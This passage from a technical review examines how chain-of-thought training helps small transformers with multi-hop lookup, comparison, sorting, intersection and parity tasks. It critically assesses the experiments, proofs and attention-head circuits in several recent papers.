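It is hard to see how those deeper layers could help a model that writes out its steps. They would help an answer-only model, which has to fit both hops into one pass, because finding Peru at layer 3 leaves five layers for finding the Andes. With written steps, the second hop gets its own pass through all 8 layers. The first pass only has to find Peru before the output, and layer 5 is early enough.

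The other results also count against this explanation. On OOD questions, the CoT-trained model gains no layers over the answer-only model, yet it answers them and the answer-only model doesn't. The 2-layer model, which has no layer 3, also reaches 99.4% on OOD questions. Earlier resolution may well be an effect of CoT training, but these models evidently don't need it to generalise.

The interventions make it unlikely that the spare layers prepare for the second pass. In principle they could, because the model can read the hidden states at "has natural feature" when it predicts the answer at the "Peru" token, and those states, including the ones in the upper layers, could already contain something about the Andes. But the states depend on "Lima", so they change when an experimenter replaces "Lima" at the bottom layer and leaves the written "Peru" in place. The pruning rule implies that the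 top predicted word stayed the same despite this change. The model therefore seems to rely on the written entity and not on anything it worked out about Peru beforehand.

Another weakness of the comparison between layer 3 and layer 5 is that it involves different tokens. The answer-only model represents the bridge entity at the first relation, where it can start combining the entity and the relation immediately, while the CoT-trained model represents it at the second relation. A two-layer difference measured at different tokens is weak evidence that one model reasons more efficiently.

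Yao and colleagues suggest that OOD questions take longer in the first pass because they are harder, and cite a study by Biran and colleagues in which pretrained models found the bridge entity later on questions they got wrong. The delay does no harm here, but in that study it could lead to a wrong answer because the models had to complete both hops in one pass.

How often a fact appears as a first hop in training might explain the delay better. At λ = 7.2, an ID fact appears as a first hop about seven times, so the model may have learned to retrieve it directly at the last token. An OOD fact never does, so the last token may receive the result only after the lookup at the "capital of" token is complete. If so, blocking attention between those two tokens in layers 4 and 5 should reduce accuracy much more on OOD questions than on ID ones.

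### How far the second pass is an atomic lookup

If the second pass uses only "has natural feature" and "Peru", it has the same information as the atomic question "Peru, has natural feature", which the model already answers correctly. The task is still new to the model because the relation now comes before the entity. The model has to predict the answer at the entity token, two positions later than in the atomic question, where it predicts the answer at the relation token.

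This is no problem for ID facts, since training includes many of them in both orders, but it includes OOD facts only in the atomic order. The OOD test therefore also measures whether the model can use a fact when the two parts of the question have swapped places. This is easier than reversing the fact itself, because the question and the answer keep their roles. Reversing the fact would mean being given Andes and having to name Peru, which language models often fail to do, a problem known as the reversal curse.

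Even the easier change could fail. A model could store separate answers for each order, and then it would have no reversed copy of any OOD fact. The 99.4% accuracy shows that the 2-layer model doesn't do this, at least not by the end of training. It must have learned to treat "Peru, has natural feature" and "has natural feature, Peru" alike.

A transformer can do this fairly easily, because attention brings information about the earlier token to the later one, so in both orders the last token ends up with the entity and the relation together. If the model represents the combination in a similar way each time, it can retrieve the same stored fact. Wang and colleagues' reasoning about grokking suggests why training would favour this solution, since one store serving both orders needs fewer facts than two. It might also explain why OOD accuracy lags behind ID accuracy, if the model first learns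 the reversed order separately for the ID facts and only later merges the two. Nobody has shown this for these models, but a patching test could. The experimenter would take a state from the atomic question about Peru, paste it into the second pass at the last token, and see at which stage of training the model still answers "Andes".

Writing "Peru" moves the second lookup to the lower layers, where the model can retrieve the fact it learned from the atomic question. The model still has to handle the reversed order, which it learns to do from the ID chains.

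### Chains of three hops

After training on only atomic and two-hop facts, the CoT-trained model could not directly answer three-hop questions of the form (e₁, r₁, r₂, r₃). But it did well when Yao and colleagues split each question into two overlapping parts, (e₁, r₁, r₂) and (e₂, r₂, r₃), and counted the whole as correct if both parts were. The model therefore had all the facts it needed and lacked only the ability to use them in sequence.

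After a two-hop question, the relation needed for the second pass is always the token just before the written entity, so training never requires the model to choose which relation to use. After a three-hop question, that token is r₃, but the second pass requires r₂. The longer question also puts a relation in the fourth position, where training always had a written entity, and requires the model to predict entities from positions five and six, which two-hop training doesn't. GPT-2-style models learn a separate vector for each position, so the failure may have as much to do with unfamiliar positions as with reasoning.

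The model that did learn to answer three-hop questions was trained on 3.6 three-hop examples for every atomic fact. Its circuit had three stages, which used e₁ and r₁, then r₂ and e₂, then r₃ and e₃. So the model can learn to pick the right relation at each point, but it doesn't learn this from two-hop examples. Yao and colleagues conclude that CoT training mostly reproduces patterns of reasoning from the training set. That seems fair for this model, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that CoT training teaches models how to think.

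Large language models have a related weakness. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* tests them on tasks from several domains that use the same procedure as in training but require more steps. Accuracy falls sharply, and the errors are concentrated at a few kinds of token position. Choosing the wrong relation after writing a correct entity would be an error of this sort, though the study doesn't establish that large models fail for the same reason as the 8-layer model.

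### Tests on pretrained models

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on real data. For the larger experiment they used the first 100,000 examples of MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions, and tested the models on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school-level word problems. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on answers only | Fine-tuned with steps |
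|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.13% | 22.79% | 74.01% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 14.56% | 19.21% | 78.81% |

The differences are large, but they don't show OOD generalisation. MetaMathQA consists largely of reworded and expanded problems from the training sets of GSM8K and another benchmark, so the test problems closely resemble the training problems. The models also write steps at test time only if they have learned to, so the comparison doesn't separate what a model learned from how much it writes before answering. That may be why answer-only fine-tuning made Llama worse.

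The models also may not have learned much about mathematics. In a shorter run, Qwen rose from 14.56% to 69.37% after only 1,000 training steps. Such a quick rise suggests that fine-tuning mostly got the model to use abilities it already had, in a format that the test could score. The small models started from random weights, so they had no such abilities to use.

A second experiment is closer to the invented facts. It uses two-hop questions about real entities, which Biran and colleagues had assembled from Wikidata. Yao and colleagues first removed questions that Llama 2 7B could answer without the starting entity or without the first relation, because it might have used shortcuts to answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,442 questions that it could already answer, with the bridge entity written out. They tested it on 2,320 questions for which it knew both facts separately but had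 failed to combine them. This is a good design because it tests the failures that written steps should repair.

The paper reports few results, however. The loss on the test questions fell during training, but the paper gives no accuracy. It gives one example, a question about the capital of an American's country of citizenship, and reports that the first token of the model's output was "Washington". Yao and colleagues present this as a success, although they had trained the model to write the country first, as in "the United States. Washington, D.C." If the output did begin with "Washington", the model skipped the bridge entity, so the example can't show that writing the step helped.

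## Comparison, sorting, intersection and composition: where written steps help

Two-hop questions suit written steps unusually well, because the entity the model writes is exactly what the next lookup needs. Other tasks combine facts differently. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, compared chained lookup, which they call composition, with three tasks in which the model has to weigh several facts against each other. Simplified examples of the four look like this:

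| Task | Question | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Which city is Alice's employer based in? | Acme | Boston |
| Comparison | Who is tallest: Alice, Bob or Chloe? | 65, 72, 68 | Bob |
| Sorting | Order Alice, Bob and Chloe by height | Alice 65, Bob 72, Chloe 68 | Alice, Chloe, Bob |
| Intersection | Who is 65 inches tall and 30 years old? | everyone who is 65 inches tall, everyone who is 30 | Alice |

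For each task, they trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers with and without written steps, for up to 200,000 training steps. Of 1,000 invented entities, 900 formed the ID group and 100 the OOD group. As in the earlier two-hop experiments, the models trained on every atomic fact but only on ID questions. The split was stricter than in those experiments, where the same entity could have facts in both groups.

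At λ = 12.6, all the models scored 1.00 on ID questions. Their OOD accuracies were:

| Task | Answers only | With steps | Accuracy of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, two relations | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sorting, three items | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sorting, four items | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Comparison, three items | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Intersection, two conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
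| Intersection, three conditions | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The answer-only model probably learned nothing about sorting OOD entities. Someone who put three names in random order would get the whole list right one time in six, or 0.17, and with four names one time in 24, or 0.04. Those are almost exactly the model's scores. (Pengmei and colleagues say they gave partial credit for sorting, but random orders would then have earned 0.33 and 0.25, so these figures look like scores for whole lists.)

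The answer-only model did well only on comparison, where steps added little as long as training data was plentiful. At λ = 3.6, the curves that Pengmei and colleagues fitted to their results level off at an accuracy of about 0.94 with steps and 0.6 without for three entities. For five entities, they level off at about 0.92 with steps and 0.25 without, while guessing among five names would give 0.20.

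The account of the two-hop failure helps explain why models can make comparisons without written steps. Each height depends only on a name and an attribute in the question, so the model can look up all three heights in parallel in its lower layers. In composition, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it falls to upper layers that never learned the OOD facts. Sorting also allows parallel lookups, so its failure must have another cause, perhaps the ordering itself or the wider range of values (0 to 100, compared with 0 to 20 for comparison).

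The range of values seems to matter. When Pengmei and colleagues used values from −20 to 20 in the comparison task, the answer-only model's estimated ceiling on "who has the most" questions about three entities fell from 0.99 to 0.83. Allen-Zhu and Li used a similar split in an earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Without written steps, their models hardly beat guessing at comparing attributes with 100 possible values, even after 2.5 million training examples. But those models learned the facts from biographies and the questions afterwards, so the range isn't the only difference.

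### Correct lists and a wrong answer

In the intersection task, the model writes nearly all its steps correctly and then names the wrong entity. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation the algorithm requires. A conventional program needs about k operations to compare k items or follow k relations, about k log k to sort k items, and about k × s to intersect k lists of s candidates each. With 1,000 entities and 51 possible values, each list has about 20 candidates, so intersection requires the most operations of the four tasks.

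The number of operations in a task is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a transformer. Composition and comparison require the same number, but without written steps the model scored 0.00 on composition and 0.91 on comparison. The number of operations that have to wait for earlier ones matters more. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats one pass through a transformer as a circuit of fixed depth, which can do many operations at once but only a limited number in sequence. Matching two lists fits within those limits because every name in the second list can be checked against the first at the same time.

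Training may still fail to find a solution that exists. He and colleagues trained small models to multiply out long sequences of elements from finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into a third. A fixed-depth solution is known for one of the groups, yet the models that wrote no steps got only a quarter of its long sequences right.

Another explanation is that the written steps leave out the hard part. In composition, the model writes the result of every lookup, but in intersection it writes only the candidates and does the matching without writing it out. Sorting falls in between, since the model writes the values but not the comparisons, and most of its errors seem to come from the comparisons. With four items, the steps were still 98% accurate, while answer accuracy fell to 83%. This explanation is also consistent with an experiment by He and colleagues,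 in which models that wrote only every second or every few intermediate products stayed at chance.

Pengmei and colleagues also tried other formats. When the model wrote just the lists and then the answer, the lists were perfect but only 1% of the answers were right. The 0.93 in the table comes from a format with an extra block, between the lists and the answer, for the entities that appear in every list. It probably doesn't mean that 93% of the traces were entirely correct, because then the model would only have had to copy a name it had just written. More likely, the lists, which make up most of the trace, were right and the extra block was wrong. Either way, this format doesn't fairly test whether a step was missing, because the model still has to find the common entity in one go. A better format would have the model go through the first list and note after each name whether it also appears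 in the second.

Neither explanation accounts for such low scores. Picking a name at random from either list would give the right answer at least 5% of the time, but the model was right only 1% of the time. It may have learned to pick mainly from the 900 entities that served as answers in training, a shortcut that fails on every OOD question. Counting how many of the wrong answers were ID entities would test this.

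The perfect lists may also be less impressive than they look. Listing everyone who is 65 inches tall means using the atomic facts backwards. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models almost never manage this, a problem known as the reversal curse, unless the training data also present the facts in reverse. The intersection examples do present them in reverse. There are only 5,100 combinations of attribute and value, so if the training lists included OOD entities, as the formal definition of the task implies, the model could have memorised every list it needed for the test.

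### The same steps in a different architecture

Pengmei and colleagues also trained a Mamba model with the same number of parameters on comparisons of five entities. Mamba reads text left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Mamba answered the ID questions perfectly, but its OOD accuracy stayed near zero with or without written steps.

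Written steps are therefore not enough by themselves, but the result doesn't show that Mamba can't compare numbers. Naming one of the five entities in the question at random would score 20%, so a model scoring near zero must usually be naming an entity that isn't in the question. It may be unable to copy an unfamiliar name from the question into the answer, which attention makes easy. The result also comes from only one task at one low setting of λ (3.6), and is weak evidence about larger models that mix the two designs.

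### A curve for the speed of learning

To compare how quickly the models learned, Pengmei and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to OOD accuracy after t training steps:

Acc(t) = L / (1 + exp(−s (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

L is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, t₀ is the training step at which it reaches half of L, and s is its steepness. The value of t₀ is a useful summary of when accuracy rises, and it was lower with written steps in every comparison setting tested. For comparisons of three entities at λ = 12.6, it was about 12,000 with written steps and between 62,000 and 65,000 without. For sorting with written steps, t₀ rose from 55,000 with three items to 85,000 with four and 118,000 with five.

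Pengmei and colleagues go further and liken learning to autocatalysis, a chemical reaction whose product speeds up the reaction. Accuracy would then grow according to

dAcc/dt = r × Acc × (1 − Acc/L)

with a constant rate r. That equation gives a logistic curve in t, but the curve they fitted is logistic in the logarithm of t. Differentiating it gives the same equation with r replaced by s/(2.3t), a rate that keeps falling as training goes on. They acknowledge that the logarithmic version is an empirical approximation, so the good fit is not evidence for the chemical mechanism.

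Some of the fitted numbers are also unreliable. One answer-only model has an estimated ceiling of 1.05, which is impossible for an accuracy, and another has a t₀ of 280,000, although training stopped at 200,000. In such cases the curve extrapolates from a model that was still improving. For sorting, the fit is typically off by 6 to 10 percentage points.

The last part of the analogy is the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy barrier and a temperature. In this analogy, harder tasks raise the barrier, more training examples raise the temperature, and written steps replace one high barrier with two lower ones. No experiment measures the barriers or the temperature separately. For sorting at λ = 3.6, the estimated rate falls from three items to four and rises again at five, which the analogy doesn't predict. The equation also adds the rates for learning the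 steps and learning the answer, as if either were enough on its own. But a model that has to write the values before it can use them should be limited by whichever part it learns more slowly.

### Right answers next to wrong steps

Partway through training, the comparison and sorting models often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. Pengmei and colleagues measured this as answer accuracy minus the share of outputs in which both the steps and the answer were right. This gap starts near zero, widens, and closes late in training. It is larger and lasts longer with more items. They interpret it as a phase in which the model has learned a shortcut to the answer and does not yet use the steps it writes.

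A model that relied entirely on its written values could also produce this gap. Suppose it writes that Alice is 64 inches tall when she is 65. Bob is the tallest either way, so the model would still get the right answer after a wrong step. For sorting, the measure gives partial credit for answers but none for partly correct outputs, which widens the gap further. The steps also became accurate sooner than the answers did, which is odd if the model was learning to answer without them. Checking whether each answer agrees with the values the model wrote would be more informative.

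Pengmei and colleagues applied causal tracing only to trained models, so their results do not show when during training the answers begin to depend on the steps. In composition, they found that the answer depended on a clear sequence of states in the middle and upper layers. In comparison and sorting with steps, no particular token stood out. However, they changed a token in the question, not in the steps. A direct test would change a value written in the steps so that a different entity was tallest, then check whether the answer changed to that entity.

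In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) ran this kind of test throughout training. Their 3-layer transformers solved arithmetic problems modulo 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19, by first writing 18 − 19. When the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number, the answer changed in models trained on clean data. They suggest that the model tends to work from the written step because that takes one operation, while working from the question takes two.

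When 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions in the training data were corrupted, the model relied on the written step early in training, then became uncertain whenever the step and question disagreed, and finally ignored the step. Pengmei and colleagues propose the reverse order, but their data contained no such errors, so both accounts could be right. Even so, longer training evidently doesn't always make answers and steps agree.

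### Rationales with shuffled words

Work on pretrained models raises a different doubt about the steps, namely whether their order matters. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write out its reasoning, scrambled the text, and gave it to a model that had to answer the question. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One pairing gave these accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on a set of hard maths problems:

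| Reasoning supplied | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences did almost no harm, and even a random jumble of words gave more than half the benefit on MMLU-Pro and about 40% of it on the maths problems. Removing sentences that declared the answer made little difference on the multiple-choice tests, so the models weren't just copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words had to come from reasoning about that particular question.

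A stated answer matters more in maths. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three large models on AIME 2025, a maths competition, making them answer immediately after reading their own scrambled reasoning. Two of them did as well with all the words shuffled as with the original text, while the third model's score fell from 91% to 62%. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer, but leaving the words in order, lowered the third model's score to 73%. On programming problems, where the answer is a whole program, shuffling the words lowered one model's score from 56% to almost zero.

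When He and colleagues cut the reasoning short, they found a similar pattern. Given the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B answered 33% correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. These experiments largely measure how well a model can pick out a result that an earlier, properly ordered computation has produced. They do not show that the model could have produced that result with the steps in any order. Where the steps carry out a long sequential computation, as in the group products, replacing them with filler or random tokens reduced the accuracy of He and colleagues' small models from perfect to chance.

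The order of the steps also matters when a model learns to write them. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions with some or all of the steps shuffled. Accuracy fell as the share of shuffled steps rose, even though the models still wrote long answers full of the usual reasoning vocabulary.

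## Attention heads that carry out one step at a time

The models that He and colleagues studied had to multiply out long sequences of group elements, which means repeating one operation many times. At each step, a model has to find the next item in the input, combine it with the result so far, and write down the new result. Researchers have worked out how a transformer could do this with very few attention heads, and they have found heads that work this way in small models.

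### A circuit for running totals

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, study tasks in which the model goes through a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_L and updates a state s after each item:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

The rule F stays the same throughout. In the parity task, the model must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0, and F flips it whenever the next bit is 1. The training text consists of the input, an end-of-input marker, and the state after each bit, in order. For the input 10110, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the final 1 means "odd".

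Applying F is easy once the model has both ingredients. The previous state is the token it has just written. The next bit is always L places further back, so to find it the model needs to know how long the input is. Cabannes and colleagues designed a two-layer circuit for this, which they call an iteration head:

- In the first layer, the last token attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position. The layer's feedforward network, which processes each token separately, subtracts that position from the last token's own position and adds 1. The result is the number of the bit to read.
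- In the second layer, the last token attends to the bit with that number and copies its value. The feedforward network then applies F.

In the example, the bits occupy positions 1 to 5 and the marker position 6. The marker also stands for the starting state, 0.

| Last token | Its position | Bit to read | Value of that bit | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker (0) | 6 | 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
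| 1 | 7 | 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last operation depends on the task, since the attention in both layers would be the same for any other F. Like the two-stage circuit for two-hop questions, the iteration head uses one pass per written step, but it gets its new information from the prompt rather than from facts stored in the weights.

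### The same circuit in trained models

Cabannes and colleagues designed the circuit on paper, then trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on inputs of up to 32 items. As expected, every token after the marker in the trained models attended to the marker in the first layer and to the correct input item in the second, almost regardless of what the items were.

They then intervened on the attention and found that the ideal pattern is both sufficient and necessary in these models. Accuracy stayed perfect when they imposed the pattern and blocked all other attention, but fell almost to chance when they removed the attention to either the marker or the required item.

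In another experiment, to test the division of labour, Cabannes and colleagues first trained a model to copy bits, a task in which F returns the next bit. They then retrained only the second layer's feedforward network on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in under 20 epochs, or passes through the data, so the attention it had learned for copying must have been usable for parity without retraining.

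Cabannes and colleagues found that the circuit also helped when they retrained the whole model. They first trained models on a task in which F multiplies the state by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Models that switched to parity after 200 epochs of this task solved parity in under 300 epochs altogether, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone. They suggest that parity is slow to learn because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so many different circuits would work and training is pulled towards several at once. Order does matter in the multiplication task, which rules out many of those circuits.

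They also suggest that code and mathematics in the training data might give large language models reusable reasoning circuits in the same way. That is possible, but the tasks here had exactly the same layout, with each state L places after its input item. Ordinary text has no such layout, so a large model would need another way to find what to read next.

Even small models don't always learn this circuit. When the vectors were too short to make the subtraction easy, some models combined each item with the one before it in the first layer, then attended only to every second input position. One-layer models also learned to write correct steps for parity, although they can't contain a two-layer circuit, so correct steps alone don't show that a model has an iteration head.

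The tests used the same range of lengths as the training data. Most of the longer test strings were new to the model, because training included only about a thousand of the more than four billion possible 32-bit strings, so the model had learned a rule rather than memorised strings. But it had learned a separate vector for each position. On a 40-bit string, the later states would fall on positions that never occurred in training, and the model would have no reliable vectors to subtract. The iteration head explains how a model can handle new strings of familiar lengths, but it gives no reason to expect success on longer ones.

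### Why written steps make parity easier to learn

A circuit that solves a task is only useful if training finds it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied whether it does on a harder version of parity, where only k of the n input bits count and the model has to discover which ones. The same k positions count in training and testing.

Suppose the first, second and fourth of five bits are secret. For the input 01010, the answer is 0, because two of the secret bits are 1. Answer-only training gives the model just that 0, while CoT training gives it the running parities 0, 1, 0.

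Without steps, no single bit helps predict the answer, because if the bits are random, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of any one bit. The model gets a useful signal only from all three secret bits together, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with k. With steps, the second running parity depends only on bit 2 and the first running parity, which the model has just written. Given that first parity, a simple correlation is enough to identify bit 2 as the relevant bit. Each token depends on very few earlier ones, a property Wen and colleagues call sparse dependence.

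They proved three results for a simplified transformer:

- A one-layer model can represent the solution without written steps, even if its number of parameters grows more slowly than nk / log n.
- Training a model of that size to find the solution without steps takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with k, written 2^Ω(k). This holds even if the model only has to do better than guessing more than half the time. It applies to any fixed number of layers, provided that training makes a fixed number of passes through the data and uses limited memory.
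- With steps, a one-layer model becomes perfectly accurate, with high probability, after roughly n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. At each step its attention is then almost entirely on the one bit it needs, with an error below 1/n⁸.

The first two results distinguish what a model can represent from what it can learn. In the two-hop experiments, written steps let a model reuse its lower layers. Here, they help even though the model could represent the solution in a single pass.

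The proof of the third result tracks the model through training. Attention starts out spread evenly over all the tokens. The feedforward network first learns the correlation between the relevant bit and the next state, which causes attention to concentrate on that bit. After that, the network only has to learn how to combine the bit with the current state.

The theorems rest on fairly strong assumptions. The model has no normalisation layers, its token vectors are random and fixed, and its other weights start from specially chosen values. Each written step depends on exactly one input bit besides the current state. The results on what the model can represent and on learning with steps also require k to be between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With natural logarithms and n = 100, even the upper limit is below 1. The theorems therefore don't cover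 the experiments in the same paper, which use at most 100 bits and standard GPT-2-style models, but the experiments are still useful evidence.

With 100 bits and a one-layer, one-head model, training without steps reached its limit on examples once k reached 4. Training with steps succeeded at every k tested from 20 to 100, and the number of examples needed grew roughly linearly with k. With 30 bits, the number needed without steps appeared to grow exponentially, though Wen and colleagues tested only k = 1 to 4, a narrow range for judging the growth rate.

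Models can learn the task without written steps if the training data is repeated. On a problem with 20 bits, 6 of them secret, nearly every model did so from 10,000 examples seen 1,000 times each. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed number of passes over the data. With written steps, five passes were enough. More data didn't always help the models without steps. One learned the task from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million.

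### One layer or two

The iteration head needs two attention layers, but Wen and colleagues need only one, probably because their inputs all have the same length. The third written step, for example, always comes at the same position and needs the same secret bit, so the model can learn a fixed table of which position reads from which. When lengths vary, the model has to find the end of the input first, which takes another layer.

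A model with such a table can find the right positions only at the length it was trained on. Adding one bit at the front would shift all the secret bits by one place and make every entry in the table wrong. The theorem guarantees perfect accuracy on all strings of n bits, including those not seen in training, but it does not cover other lengths or other secret sets.

### Measuring how concentrated attention is

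Wen and colleagues tested whether attention becomes sparse in practice by measuring its entropy. They divided the entropy of each head's attention at each token by the largest possible value, so that 0 means all the attention is on one token and 1 means it is spread evenly. A head's score on a text is the lowest value it reaches at any token. In the parity experiments, the scores fell sharply as accuracy jumped, both with and without written steps. In the run with a million examples, which failed, they stayed high.

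The timing suggests that sparse attention matters, but a model that has found the right bits would attend to them whether or not sparsity matters. A better test would be to block or impose the attention pattern, as Cabannes and colleagues did.

Wen and colleagues also measured Qwen2-7B on school maths problems from GSM8K. Scores were lower when the text included a worked solution than when it gave only the answer, and they take this as evidence that real reasoning steps have sparse dependence too. But the score is a minimum over tokens, so longer texts tend to score lower. Both texts begin with the same question, where the attention is identical, and the worked solution adds many more tokens at which the minimum could occur. Averaging over tokens, or comparing texts of equal length, would remove this bias. A head that always attends to the first token would also get a perfect score without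 selecting anything relevant.

Their other comparison avoids the length problem by giving two models the same worked solutions. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was trained further on mathematics, scored lower than Qwen2-7B. This is consistent with the idea that training on steps makes attention sparser, though the extra training data also differed from ordinary text in many other ways.

### The Minimal Context Hypothesis

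The parity results concern new strings from the same distribution as the training data. *Learning Minimal Contexts*, an ICLR 2026 paper, extends the idea to arithmetic problems entirely outside the training distribution. Its Minimal Context Hypothesis is that language models generalise by picking out a small set of tokens sufficient to predict the next one and ignoring the rest.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch and varied whether the training data included written steps, whether the prompt included worked examples, how diverse the training data were, and whether the test inputs matched the training inputs in format. Models trained on written steps generalised robustly to new problems. A matching format improved the results further, and worked examples in the prompt were not necessary. Because the models were small, it is uncertain how far the result extends to large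 pretrained ones.

Written addition illustrates why a small context could help. To add 4,718 and 2,356, a person starts with 8 + 6, writes 4 and carries 1. Someone who has only added three-digit numbers has done that step before, even if these numbers are new. If a model predicts the result of this step from only the two digits and any carry, the unfamiliar thousands digits can't affect its prediction. But ignoring other tokens doesn't help if the relevant ones are new, such as a symbol that never occurred in training.

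The evidence about which tokens the models use comes from saliency maps, which score each input token's influence on a prediction, commonly by how much the output would respond to a very small change in that token's vector. The hypothesis predicts stable, concentrated maps in the models trained on steps, but a map can also be concentrated on the wrong tokens. The scores can suggest which tokens to test, but they don't establish which are sufficient or necessary for the prediction. If a model is already certain, for example, a small change to a token's vector may have almost no effect even though deleting the token would change the answer.

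*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses a more direct measure on natural text. It finds the shortest stretch of text immediately before the next word from which a language model still predicts that word correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. This tests sufficiency, but only for an unbroken run of recent tokens, and the tokens that matter in a calculation may be scattered. In the parity example, writing the third state requires the bit at position 3 and the state at position 8, so the shortest adequate stretch has six tokens, most of which carry no information about the answer.

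The iteration head also needs the end-of-input marker to find the right bit. The marker doesn't affect which state is correct, but removing it makes the circuit fail. A set of tokens that is sufficient in principle to determine the correct state may therefore be too small for a particular model. To test a proposed minimal context, an experimenter could replace every token outside it with a random one and check that the prediction stays the same, then change one token inside it and check that the prediction changes to the new correct value.

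### Learning the steps from final answers alone

All these models learned from steps the experimenters wrote. The models in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* generated their own steps, and their only feedback was a reward for the correct final answer.

The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. For example, the chains might be A → B → C → D and P → Q → R → S, with B as the starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets the reward if it ends at D. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot always give the answer immediately once the chains are long enough, so it needs to write out the intermediate points.

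However, a model can get the reward without taking the direct route through C. The researchers set weights by hand so that a model steps backwards most of the time but still nearly always finishes at the right end, after a long detour. It is therefore not obvious that training should find the direct route.

They proved that it does if some training examples are easy. Let n be the length of each chain and c the share of examples that start within some fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model takes a correct forward step from any point with probability at least 1 − ε. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

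Easy examples matter because an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on whether its earlier steps were good. Long chains are likely to include a jump, which makes their reward nearly random. If 10% of steps were jumps, about 66% of four-step walks would avoid them, but only 31% of eleven-step walks and 0.5% of fifty-step walks.

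The proof covers a one-layer model with simplified, linear attention, and only part of it is trained. The model must start with a slight preference for forward steps over backward ones. The theorem also requires the training examples to be either easy or hard, with none in between, though the researchers think this condition is an artefact of the proof. In their experiments, they trained all the weights from small random values, and the main results held.

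In the test described earlier, the model was trained on at most four steps and tested on eleven. Each chain had 12 points, and the model solved every example by the direct route. A model trained on all starting points answered 99.3% of questions correctly and used the direct route in 94.2% of cases, so the easier training data gave slightly better results even on the hard questions.

This is generalisation to more steps but not to longer prompts, since every training prompt contained two full chains of 12 points. The researchers also shuffled the points for each example, so any link could occur among the last four steps and the model could practise all of them. The model also had no position vectors. In the version the theorem covers, the next step depends only on the current point and the list of links, so the eleventh step is no different from the first. An iteration head with learned positions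 doesn't have this advantage.

The researchers also trained two pretrained language models by reinforcement learning on shuffled systems of equations. Each system had 15 variables with values of 0 or 1, and the model had to find one of them. The difficulty was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to that variable. These are the accuracies on chains of 14, where guessing would score 50%:

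| Chain lengths in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Models that never trained on the hardest problems did far better on them than models trained only on those problems. Greater variety in the training data doesn't explain this, because Qwen scored 96.8% when trained on three levels of difficulty spread from easy to hard, but 52.9% when trained on three hard levels. Training only on very simple examples also failed, so the range of difficulty matters.

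Both models had learned to write explanations long before this training, which fits the theorem's assumption of some initial ability. The experiment therefore shows reinforcement learning extending an existing ability to longer problems rather than creating it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues study a related case in which the initial ability comes from a few long, step-by-step solutions to parity among many short ones. They analyse how reinforcement learning can then improve on next-token training.

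### Where each account predicts failure

The four accounts differ in how directly researchers have observed the mechanism, and in what should make it fail:

| Account | Where it comes from | When it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration head | designed by hand, then found in trained models and tested by intervention | at positions beyond those in training |
| Sparse dependence | proved for a simplified model; matching attention seen in a trained one-layer model | when a step depends on several unknown tokens at once |
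| Minimal contexts | inferred from saliency maps of trained models | when the relevant tokens are unfamiliar |
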